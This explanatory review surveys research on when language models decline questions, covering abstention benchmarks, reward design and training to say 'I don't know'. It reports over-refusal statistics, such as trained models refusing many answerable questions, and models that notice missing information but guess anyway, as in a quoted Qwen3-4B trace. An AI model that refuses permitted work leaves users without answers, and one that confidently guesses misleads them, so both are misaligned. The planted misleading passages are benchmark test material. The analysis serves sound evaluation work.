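It is hard to tell from free text whether a model has declined. When Khoeurn and colleagues had a language model judge this, it agreed with human reviewers on only 45 of 80 ratings. A simple rule, which looked for the refusal phrase in replies under 400 characters, agreed on 67.

A fixed output format removes this guesswork because a program can count refusals exactly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made every model reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. The first field is the decision, either "answer" or "abstain", and the others hold the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. While the model writes, a grammar blocks any token that would break the format, so the decision field can contain only one of those two words.

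The grammar ensures that software can read the decision, but the decision itself may still be wrong. The grammar also does not link the fields, so a model could write "abstain" and still fill in an answer. An application should ignore the answer field whenever the model abstains.

### Missing and misleading passages

Setiawan used this format in GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that puts the same questions to a model with different passages. It has 500 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from Natural Questions, a collection in which most questions need only one fact. The model always receives five passages, in one of four conditions:

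- **Supportive:** all five come from the passages that the dataset marks as evidence, with repeats where there are fewer than five.
- **Degraded:** three are evidence passages, and two are on a related topic but lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five are related but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one evidence passage now supports a wrong answer, and the other four are related but lack the answer.

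To make the misleading passages, software replaced the answer with another name of the same type, or shifted a year or number. For a question about who is president of India, it replaced Ram Nath Kovind with Jaime Jarrín in a passage about the president taking office on 25 July 2017. It found an acceptable replacement for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items. Setiawan checked 200 replacements by hand and judged 13% to be broken, including one that made a brewery the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. Leaving out the broken ones hardly changed the results.

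The three models were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models behind leading assistants. Setiawan ran them in compressed form on a single consumer graphics card.

Setiawan compared five policies. The first tells the model to use only the context. The second adds an instruction to abstain if the context lacks enough information, and the third also asks the model to reason about this step by step. The last two compare the result with what the model answers from memory. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset. "Right answers lost" is the share of questions the model declined among those it had answered correctly under the second policy with supportive passages. That policy's own loss with supportive passages is therefore zero by definition.

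| Policy | Questions answered, misleading | Questions answered, supportive | Right answers lost, supportive | Right answers lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Explicit instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| The same, with reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

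With the explicit instruction, no model answered more than 1% of either dataset's questions when the evidence was missing. With one altered passage, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were right, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

The models decline questions with missing evidence partly because of the format. Even the first policy included a decision field with "abstain" as an option. Under that policy, Llama and Qwen answered less than 4% of these questions, though Phi answered 26.7% on Natural Questions. GRAB-RAG therefore does not show what these models do when nothing in the prompt mentions declining.

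The average of 41.6% also combines very different results from the two datasets. With the explicit instruction, the models answered 62.9% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions and 20.3% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a changed name disrupts the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question needs, and that the models notice. A simpler explanation is that each HotpotQA question has two evidence passages, but the misleading condition includes only the altered one. A model may decline because the other facts it needs are often missing, without noticing the error. The Natural Questions figure is the better measure of how often models answer from a wrong passage.

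Asking for reasoning made little difference, but this was a weak test because the grammar puts the decision before the explanation. The models therefore had to commit to a decision before writing any reasoning. A format with the explanation first would be a fairer test.

Even with supportive passages, the explicit instruction suppressed some correct answers. Compared with the first policy, it turned 378 answers out of 3,000 into refusals. By a strict comparison with the reference answers, 205 of these had been wrong and 173 right.

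Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading case as a failure, even a correct one. However, the models were instructed to use only the passages, and an altered passage about a single fact usually meets the definition of sufficient context. A model that answers "Jaime Jarrín" has followed its instructions. It could also rarely have detected the altered fact from memory, since the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without any passages. The problem is mainly the instruction to use only the passages.

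### Comparing the answer with the model's memory

The conflict check looks for a second opinion in the model's parametric knowledge. The model first answers from the passages under the explicit instruction. It then answers the question again without them. The system applies these rules in order:

1. If the model abstained with the passages, abstain.
2. If it abstained from memory, or gave that answer a confidence below 50, keep the answer from the passages.
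3. If the two answers agree, keep the answer from the passages.
4. Otherwise, abstain.

Two answers agree if their word-overlap score is at least 0.8. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. For example, "Lynn" and "Tami Lynn" share one word and contain three between them, so they score 2/3 and count as a conflict even if they refer to the same singer.

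The check lowered the answer rate on misleading cases from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also blocked half of the right answers when the passages were supportive. Differences in wording explain only part of this loss, since the check still blocked 40.4% of the right answers with the threshold lowered to 0.2. The larger problem is that the models' answers from memory were often wrong. The average reported confidence in these answers was 91.4, so the cutoff of 50 filtered out almost none of them, and the check blocked correct answers from the passages when they conflicted with confident wrong answers from memory.

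The check also does little when the model rarely answers from memory. Phi declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions when given no passages, so the check nearly always left Phi's first decision unchanged. Phi's answer rate on misleading cases fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

For most uses, the check does more harm than good. If 5 of 100 questions come with a misleading passage and the rest with good ones, it prevents one or two wrong answers but blocks about half of the right ones.

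The entailment check replaces the word comparison with a small classifier trained to judge whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. It compares each passage with the statement that the model's answer from memory is correct, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts that statement. This check is more tolerant of differences in wording. When the passages were supportive, it blocked 31.0% of the right answers. When they were degraded, it blocked 51.4%, nearly as many as the conflict check.

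It cannot catch an error that the model's memory shares, because the passage then doesn't contradict that memory. Setiawan gives this as the reason none of Llama's remaining answers to misleading Natural Questions cases were right. The model's memory should rarely match a planted error, though, since the software took the planted names from a general pool. An altered passage can also get through if the model has no confident memory of the answer, or if the small model detects no contradiction.

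To find out how many of the lost right answers were due to bad memory, Setiawan gave the entailment check the correct answer instead of the remembered one. This is possible only in an experiment, and Setiawan ran it only for Llama on Natural Questions. With supportive passages, the share of right answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. Better memory alone would not fix the check, though, because with degraded passages the share fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%. This may be because the small model treated some of the related passages that lack the answer as contradictions.

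### Larger models

*RefusalBench*, which Muhamed and colleagues published at a conference in March 2026, covers more than 30 models, including leading ones from 2024 and 2025. They started from 200 answerable questions, half with one passage and half with ten, of which up to five were relevant. Four language models then used 176 written recipes to introduce flaws into the questions or passages, and kept a case only if all four approved it. Mild flaws left the question answerable, while medium and severe ones called for a refusal. This produced 1,600 cases with one passage and 1,506 with ten. A human expert accepted 93.1% of the one-passage cases checked and 88.3% of the ten-passage cases checked.

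Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with one passage (73.0%), and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with ten (47.4%). A refusal counts only if it has the right code, so these figures understate how often the models refused when they should have. With one passage, the Claude models answered only about 11% of the cases they should have refused, so many of their errors were refusals for the wrong reason. Models tended to choose the code for missing information whatever the flaw. When the flaw was the wrong level of detail, the best model identified it only 31.1% of the time. A wrong code could lead a user to look for another document when the question only needs rewording.

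The models also differed in how they traded wrongly answering against wrongly refusing. With one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable cases but refused 62.8% of the answerable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 21.5% and refused 17.8%. These false refusal rates probably overstate what users would see with clean passages, because the test passages had mild flaws. All the leading models had answered the original one-passage questions correctly.

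The models missed flaws more often when they had more passages. On average, they answered 12% of the cases with missing information when they had one passage and 57% when they had ten. For contradictions, the figures were 12% and 44%. Some answers may have been legitimate, since the expert rejected 13% of the sampled ten-passage cases with missing information.

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on material closer to office work. They built 983 cases from 491 real queries in the logs of Chinese companies, in fields such as medicine, law and energy. In 447 cases the search results contain irrelevant documents, in 227 they lack the needed evidence, and in 309 they contradict each other. Miao and colleagues created most of the gaps and contradictions artificially, because few occurred in the logs. Each query comes with about eight requirements on matters such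 as format, tone, citations and what to do about missing evidence.

When evidence was missing, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of the time, while the worst, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, declined 6.6% of the time. When documents contradicted each other, DeepSeek-R1 pointed this out most often, in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

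A rule about declining also competes with the other requirements. On the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model met 83.8% of the requirements but met all of them in only 26.8% of its replies. Most of this gap can be explained by the number of requirements. If a model meets each of 8.4 requirements independently with probability 0.838, it meets all of them with probability 0.838^8.4, or about 0.23. Miao and colleagues instead treat the gap as a separate failure to combine requirements.

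Miao and colleagues compared cases that included explicit rules for handling evidence with cases that did not. All 13 models recognized contradictions significantly more often when the prompt had such rules, but only 2 showed a significant difference in how often they declined when evidence was missing. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so the two groups of cases may also differ in subject or difficulty.

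Setiawan's small models declined almost perfectly when evidence was missing, while these larger ones did not, possibly because the tasks differ. Setiawan's questions have short factual answers, and the format requires the model to either answer or abstain. The requests in *EnterpriseRAG* are open-ended, so a model can write a useful-looking report from partial evidence. Neither study tested the other's format, so it is unclear how much an explicit decision field would help larger models.

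### Sufficient passages can still be wrong

A model instructed to answer only from its sources must judge whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. The instruction can also have it check whether the passages contradict each other, since it can read both sides. But the instruction cannot establish whether the passages are correct. If the only relevant passage names the wrong president, the prompt may contain no sign of the error. The outdated *Minecraft* wiki has the same problem, although nobody altered it.

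Detecting such an error requires information from outside the passages. The model's memory is one source, but the two checks show that it is unreliable in small models. Setiawan proposes looking for agreement across retrieved passages or running a second, independent search. Both methods would need sources that do not copy one another, since copies of the same mistake would also agree.

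## Training a model to decline

A developer who can train the model does not have to rely on the prompt. Training has two stages, and both can encourage guessing. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, for instance by having it imitate good replies or by rewarding the better replies it writes.

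### Why training and grading favor guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining leads to hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the model still learns what sentences about birthdays look like. It will produce such sentences about that person, and most of them will be false.

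Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones when half are of each kind. The model sorts them by calling a statement valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Let e be the share of the model's own statements that are false, and m the share of statements it sorts wrongly. Then

e ≥ 2m − v − δ.

Here v is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is small for birthdays. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model classifies birthdays no better than chance, m is about 1/2, and nearly everything it writes about them is false.

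The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough minimum for a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the same share to estimate how much the text leaves out.

Hallucinations are avoidable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Post-training could in principle teach a model to do the same, and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how models are graded. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is unsure can gain points only by guessing. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but "I don't know" may still score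 lower under its rubric than a fair reply that contains false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini.

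This argument shows what a score rewards, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape the models people use. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Scores affect models through developers, who use the scores to choose data, training methods and models.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Exams have long penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question and adding penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

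When a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, models can't adjust to it, and their ranking depends on whether the penalty is high enough to favor cautious models over bold ones. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every penalty level by declining whenever its chance of being right falls below the threshold the penalty sets. The 2026 article calls a question that states its penalty "open rubric".

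Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a simple remedy for hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they do not. When the question stated no penalty for wrong answers, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring, all four models scored higher with the remedy than without it, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

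At zero penalty, the instructions tell the model never to decline, so the remedy there was instead for the model to pick the better of its two answers. The experiment therefore does not show that stating the rules removes the loss of accuracy caused by declining.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal treats all mistakes on a question alike, but reply that a penalty matched to real harm would vary with the problem, the application and the users. They also concede that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedges and requests for clarification.

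In practice, users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could follow every stated threshold and still guess when a question mentions none. Open-rubric tests measure whether a model can adjust how often it declines, so the developer still has to decide how it should behave by default. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much.

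### How a reward treats a declined reply

The same incentive exists in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model writes replies and receives a numerical reward for each. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of replies to one question. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which two are correct, two decline and four are wrong. If a correct reply earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the group's mean reward is 0.25. If a wrong reply earns −1 instead and declining still earns 0, the mean is −0.25.

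| Reply | Number | Two-way reward | Difference from mean | Three-way reward | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.25 |
| Declined | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

Training with the two-way reward discourages declining exactly as much as being wrong, while training with the three-way reward encourages declining. When all eight replies in a group either decline or are wrong, the two-way reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-way reward still favors declining over being wrong.

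More generally, let R be the number of right replies in a group of n, W the number of wrong ones and c the penalty for a wrong reply. The mean reward is (R − cW)/n. Declining earns 0, which is above the mean when R < cW. If p is the share of attempted answers that are right, this is the same as

p < c / (1 + c),

the threshold rule for when declining is the better bet. The training thus applies the rule without asking the model how confident it is, because the sampled replies supply an estimate of p. It can only reinforce declining, however, if at least one reply in the group declines.

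### What a three-way reward achieved

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this three-way reward and also divided each difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the example, this changes +0.25 to about +0.30 and −0.75 to about −0.90. For comparison, they trained models with a two-way reward of +1 for a correct reply and −1 for anything else. After the division, these rewards are equivalent to 1 and 0.

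Training discourages declining only when correct replies outnumber wrong ones. The paper's account is slightly off because it describes training as penalizing declining whenever a group contains a declined reply and at least one correct reply. In the example, two replies are correct, and declining still scores above the mean.

Wei and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from a benchmark called CRAG. They tested them on CRAG and on three benchmarks that they had not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the averages over all four for Llama with retrieved documents:

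| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitating reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

This comparison of two rewards is more direct evidence for the incentive argument than a survey of benchmarks, because both rewards were used to train the same model on the same questions. The reward that counted only accuracy almost eliminated declining. Compared with that reward, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9. The three-way reward is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the value of a right one.

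With the three-way reward, Qwen's share of right answers fell slightly compared with no training, from 38.6% to 37.6%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%. The reward favors answering only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong, but the training did not fully carry over to harder questions. On MuSiQue, Llama gave 15.0% right answers and 15.9% wrong ones, so just over half of its answers were wrong.

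Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, p, is above (1 + r)/2. Their results are for Llama on the CRAG benchmark.

| Reward for declining | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
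| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for declining, which gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score favors the model trained with this reward, because both count right, declined and wrong replies the same way. If a wrong answer subtracts three times what a right one adds, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6. The ranking changes when a wrong answer subtracts about 1.7 times what a right one adds. A developer should therefore set the reward for declining according to the harm that wrong answers do in the intended use.

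### Training on examples of declining

An older approach trains the model to imitate examples of declining. *R-Tuning* (2023) applied this to language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In its main version, the model gives an answer and expresses how sure it is. A variant refuses outright, with phrases such as "I do not know the answer". Given sets of unanswerable questions, this variant refused most of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely did.

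It is hard to decide which training questions should have "I don't know" as their answer. Wei and colleagues built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They had the model answer each question 256 times and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong. This rule relabels only questions that the model has almost no chance of getting right. A model with a 2% chance of being right will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, since 0.98^256 is about 0.006. Training then teaches it to answer that question, although it is nearly always wrong.

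The labels also become outdated as the model learns. Wei and colleagues give this as the reason their three-way reward did not improve when they added a bonus for declining a similar list of hopeless questions.

In their tests, Llama with R-Tuning still gave wrong answers to 48.8% of questions when it had retrieved documents. But it declined too often on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems unlike the training questions. Llama solved 83.0% of these problems before training. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

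R-Tuning may not be the only cause of the math result. Llama's score also fell to 16.3% on these problems after training on reference answers with no examples of declining. It may have learned to answer without working through the problem first. If so, some of the refusals after R-Tuning could be appropriate, because the model could no longer solve the problems.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) presents Trust-Align, a method for training a model to answer only from the retrieved documents and to decline if they do not contain the answer. The method uses direct preference optimization, which takes a better and a worse reply to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

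### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, wanted refusals to include an explanation of what information is missing. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A refusal that identifies y as undefined is more useful than one that gives a different reason.

They started with Qwen2.5 3B and trained it in two steps. It first imitated about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, on subjects from mathematics to medicine. Reinforcement learning followed, with a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for the correct format, the rewards were:

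| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" without it | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A second language model judged whether the explanation matched a reference.

These rewards teach a model to recognize flawed questions, not to admit when it doesn't know the answer. Let a be the model's estimated probability that a question is answerable, and p its estimated probability of answering correctly if the question is answerable. Answering then earns ap on average, while declining with the right explanation earns (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a. If the model is certain that the question is answerable, answering earns p and declining earns −1, so guessing is better however small p is. Even if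 the model has no chance of answering correctly, declining earns more only if the question is more likely to be unanswerable than answerable.

On Liang and colleagues' own test, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2%. The smaller model declined and gave the right explanation for 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its false refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

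Most of that test comes from the same collections as the training examples. On two benchmarks not used in training, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose by only about 10 points, from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. Prompting alone also produced much of the gain. With five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions in the main test and explained 44.4% correctly.

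Liang and colleagues conclude that their training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But when they left the unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy on answerable ones reached 67.5%, about 10 points higher than when they included them. That version hardly ever declined, refusing 0.5% of the answerable questions and 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

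Without the −1 penalty for wrongly declining, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but false refusals rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%. A penalty of −0.5 brought false refusals down to 22.8%.

### An independent test of the trained models

The developers of these methods reported success on tests they chose themselves. Thakur and colleagues ran two Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1 on *DECLINECRAFT*, with one search per question, and compared them with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from.

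| Model | Correct abstention rate | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

(The two approximate figures come from dividing each model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on the questions it attempted.)

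After training, all three models declined far more unanswerable questions, but they also declined more answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The original 3B model had scored 43.2% on those questions, which means many of the refusals replaced correct answers.

Still, Trust-Align did not decline at random. If the original 3B model had randomly declined enough questions to attempt only 43.6% of the answerable ones, its correct abstention rate would have risen to about 71%, well short of Trust-Align's 89.3%. The original model's scores also imply that it was about 57% accurate on the questions Trust-Align answered, compared with 43.2% on those Trust-Align declined. Trust-Align got 52.2% of the questions it answered right, so the training did not improve its answers.

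Part of Abstain-R1's gain comes from its own prompt template. When Thakur and colleagues used this template with the original Qwen2.5 3B, that model's correct abstention rate rose to 75.7%, and it attempted 75.9% of answerable questions. The template alone thus accounts for 40 of the 52 points that separate Abstain-R1 from the original model with the standard prompt. Training added the other 12 points and lowered the share of answerable questions attempted by about 3 points.

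Thakur and colleagues compared these results with the best correct abstention rate that any of their other models reached while attempting at least a given share of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted a larger share of answerable questions (78.7%). The Trust-Align models scored higher than 87.7%, but by less than the margin of error. They conclude that training moved the models along the trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions, but not beyond it.

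The original 3B model was well short of that trade-off. Gemma 3 27B attempted about the same share of answerable questions and had a correct abstention rate of 71.3%. Fine-tuning therefore let small models match a balance that larger models had already achieved on these two measures, which is useful to someone who can only run a small model.

The test also differs from the tasks the methods were designed for. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents, on questions that were themselves flawed. Trust-Align is meant to decline when the documents lack the answer, while *DECLINECRAFT* also accepts answers from memory. This mismatch probably explains only part of why Trust-Align declines so often, because the 3B model declined 56% of answerable questions, and the supporting passage was missing for just 9%.

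A prompt can produce a similar shift in models without special training. Thakur and colleagues gave nine configurations the context-only instruction from *RefusalBench* and a single retrieved passage. The configurations declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. But in many of those false refusals they were following the instruction, since the passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

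### Model size and release date

Thakur and colleagues found no clear sign among their 27 models that larger and newer models are better at declining without special training. Each range below covers the models in its row, with reasoning both on and off where a user can switch it.

| Models | Correct abstention rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3 Flash | 71.3–87.7% | 56.8–76.2% |
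| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 65.0–83.3% | 69.3–72.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | 56.7–71.3% | 53.5–64.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 68.1% |
| Command A 111B | 69.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 59.0–70.3% | 71.2–73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | 33.0–60.0% | 60.8–72.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.3% | 71.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 52.8–57.7% | 64.8–72.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B, 32B and 235B | 35.0–63.4% | 60.1–71.9% |
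| Qwen3.5 27B, 35B and 122B | 15.6–46.3% | 72.6–77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 72.0% |

Thakur and colleagues used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no trend. Correct abstention had a correlation of −0.24 with the number of parameters, across the 20 models with published weights, and −0.16 with release date, across all 27 models. Neither was statistically significant. But accuracy clearly rose with size, with a correlation of 0.60.

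The lack of a significant trend is weak evidence that no trend exists. With 27 models, a correlation must reach about 0.38 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Ten of the models also come from one company, Alibaba. The result for release date changes if premise denials count as refusals, and the recent Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next models often deny premises.

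The differences between model families are easier to see. Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy in the study, 77.2% with reasoning off, but it declined only 36.0% of the questions it should have declined. Gemma 4 31B, also with reasoning off, was less accurate, at 69.5%, but declined 83.3% of such questions.

### Leading models

Thakur and colleagues left out the most capable commercial models to limit costs, but the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues included four that were among the leaders in late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy of comparing two answers, they all had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's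 answers were wrong, even though it had been instructed to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, showed a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The website Live in the Future reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model up to then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. At those rates, declining every question would have been better than GPT-5.5's answers if a wrong answer did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, and they may decline more readily.

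## Reasoning that notices missing evidence and answers anyway

Suppose a payphone call costs $0.20 a minute after the sixteenth minute, and a model is asked the price of a 36-minute call. Nobody can answer without the rate for the first sixteen minutes. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) report that a reasoning model typically soon writes in its trace that this rate is missing. It then assumes a rate, works through possible cases for thousands of tokens and gives an exact price.

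In one published trace, Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, worked on a problem in which John goes to physical therapy for 6 weeks at $125 per hour. The model wrote that the problem gives neither the number of sessions per week nor their length, and concluded that there was not enough information. It then reasoned that the user wanted an answer and that such problems usually expect a number. It assumed a single one-hour session each week and answered $750.

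The final reply did mention this assumption, but Li and Gu's grading still counts it as an unsupported answer.

A language model read each reasoning trace without the final answer and judged whether it identified a missing premise, an ambiguity or an inconsistency. Qwen3-4B's traces did so for 316 of 404 unanswerable questions, but Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of these (42.7%). It failed to decline 214 questions in total, so about 63% of its failures came after it had identified the problem.

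The judge may have missed some cases where a model recognized a question's flaw. One physics question was "What is its oscillation frequency?", with no system named. Qwen3-4B wrote that the question didn't specify a system, but the judge recorded that the model had not recognized the flaw.

### Models trained to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the tests did not include current assistants. Two of the models are reasoning models built from ordinary ones, so each can be compared fairly directly with the model it was built from. R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and s1.1 is a version of Qwen2.5 32B.

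| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions were slightly more accurate but abstained far less often. The headline 24% drop in abstentions is the average of two falls, of 20 and 28 percentage points. The relative drop is about 35%.

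The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the four test sets in these subjects by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. They also cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy rose with more reasoning, but its abstention stayed about the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 showed no steady trend. On the altered graduate-level science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

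Part of the drop for s1.1 may come from the test procedure. The researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after the trace to make the model finish, and this cue encourages a definite answer.

The benchmark offers only weak evidence that rewards favoring guessing are the cause. Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered average abstention from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion one. These changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than the drops in the table.

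Kirichenko and colleagues also found more expressions of uncertainty when their judge read the traces as well as the answers. But counting those expressions as abstention produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question its own work. A model that expresses doubt about nearly everything will do so even on questions it can answer, so a doubt in the trace is weaker evidence than a specific statement of what is missing.

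A system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's question, recovered some of the lost abstention. It described when a model should decline, and it helped both ordinary and reasoning models without many more false refusals. Li and Gu tried a shorter, two-sentence instruction, which told the model to answer if the given information allowed it and otherwise to abstain. Qwen3-4B then declined 74.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, while its false refusals rose only from 0% to 0.6%.

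### The same model with thinking on and off

A reasoning model writes a trace and has also had further training, so comparing it with its ordinary counterpart doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 13 models whose reasoning, or "thinking", users can switch on and off. Each model answered the same *Minecraft* questions in both modes.

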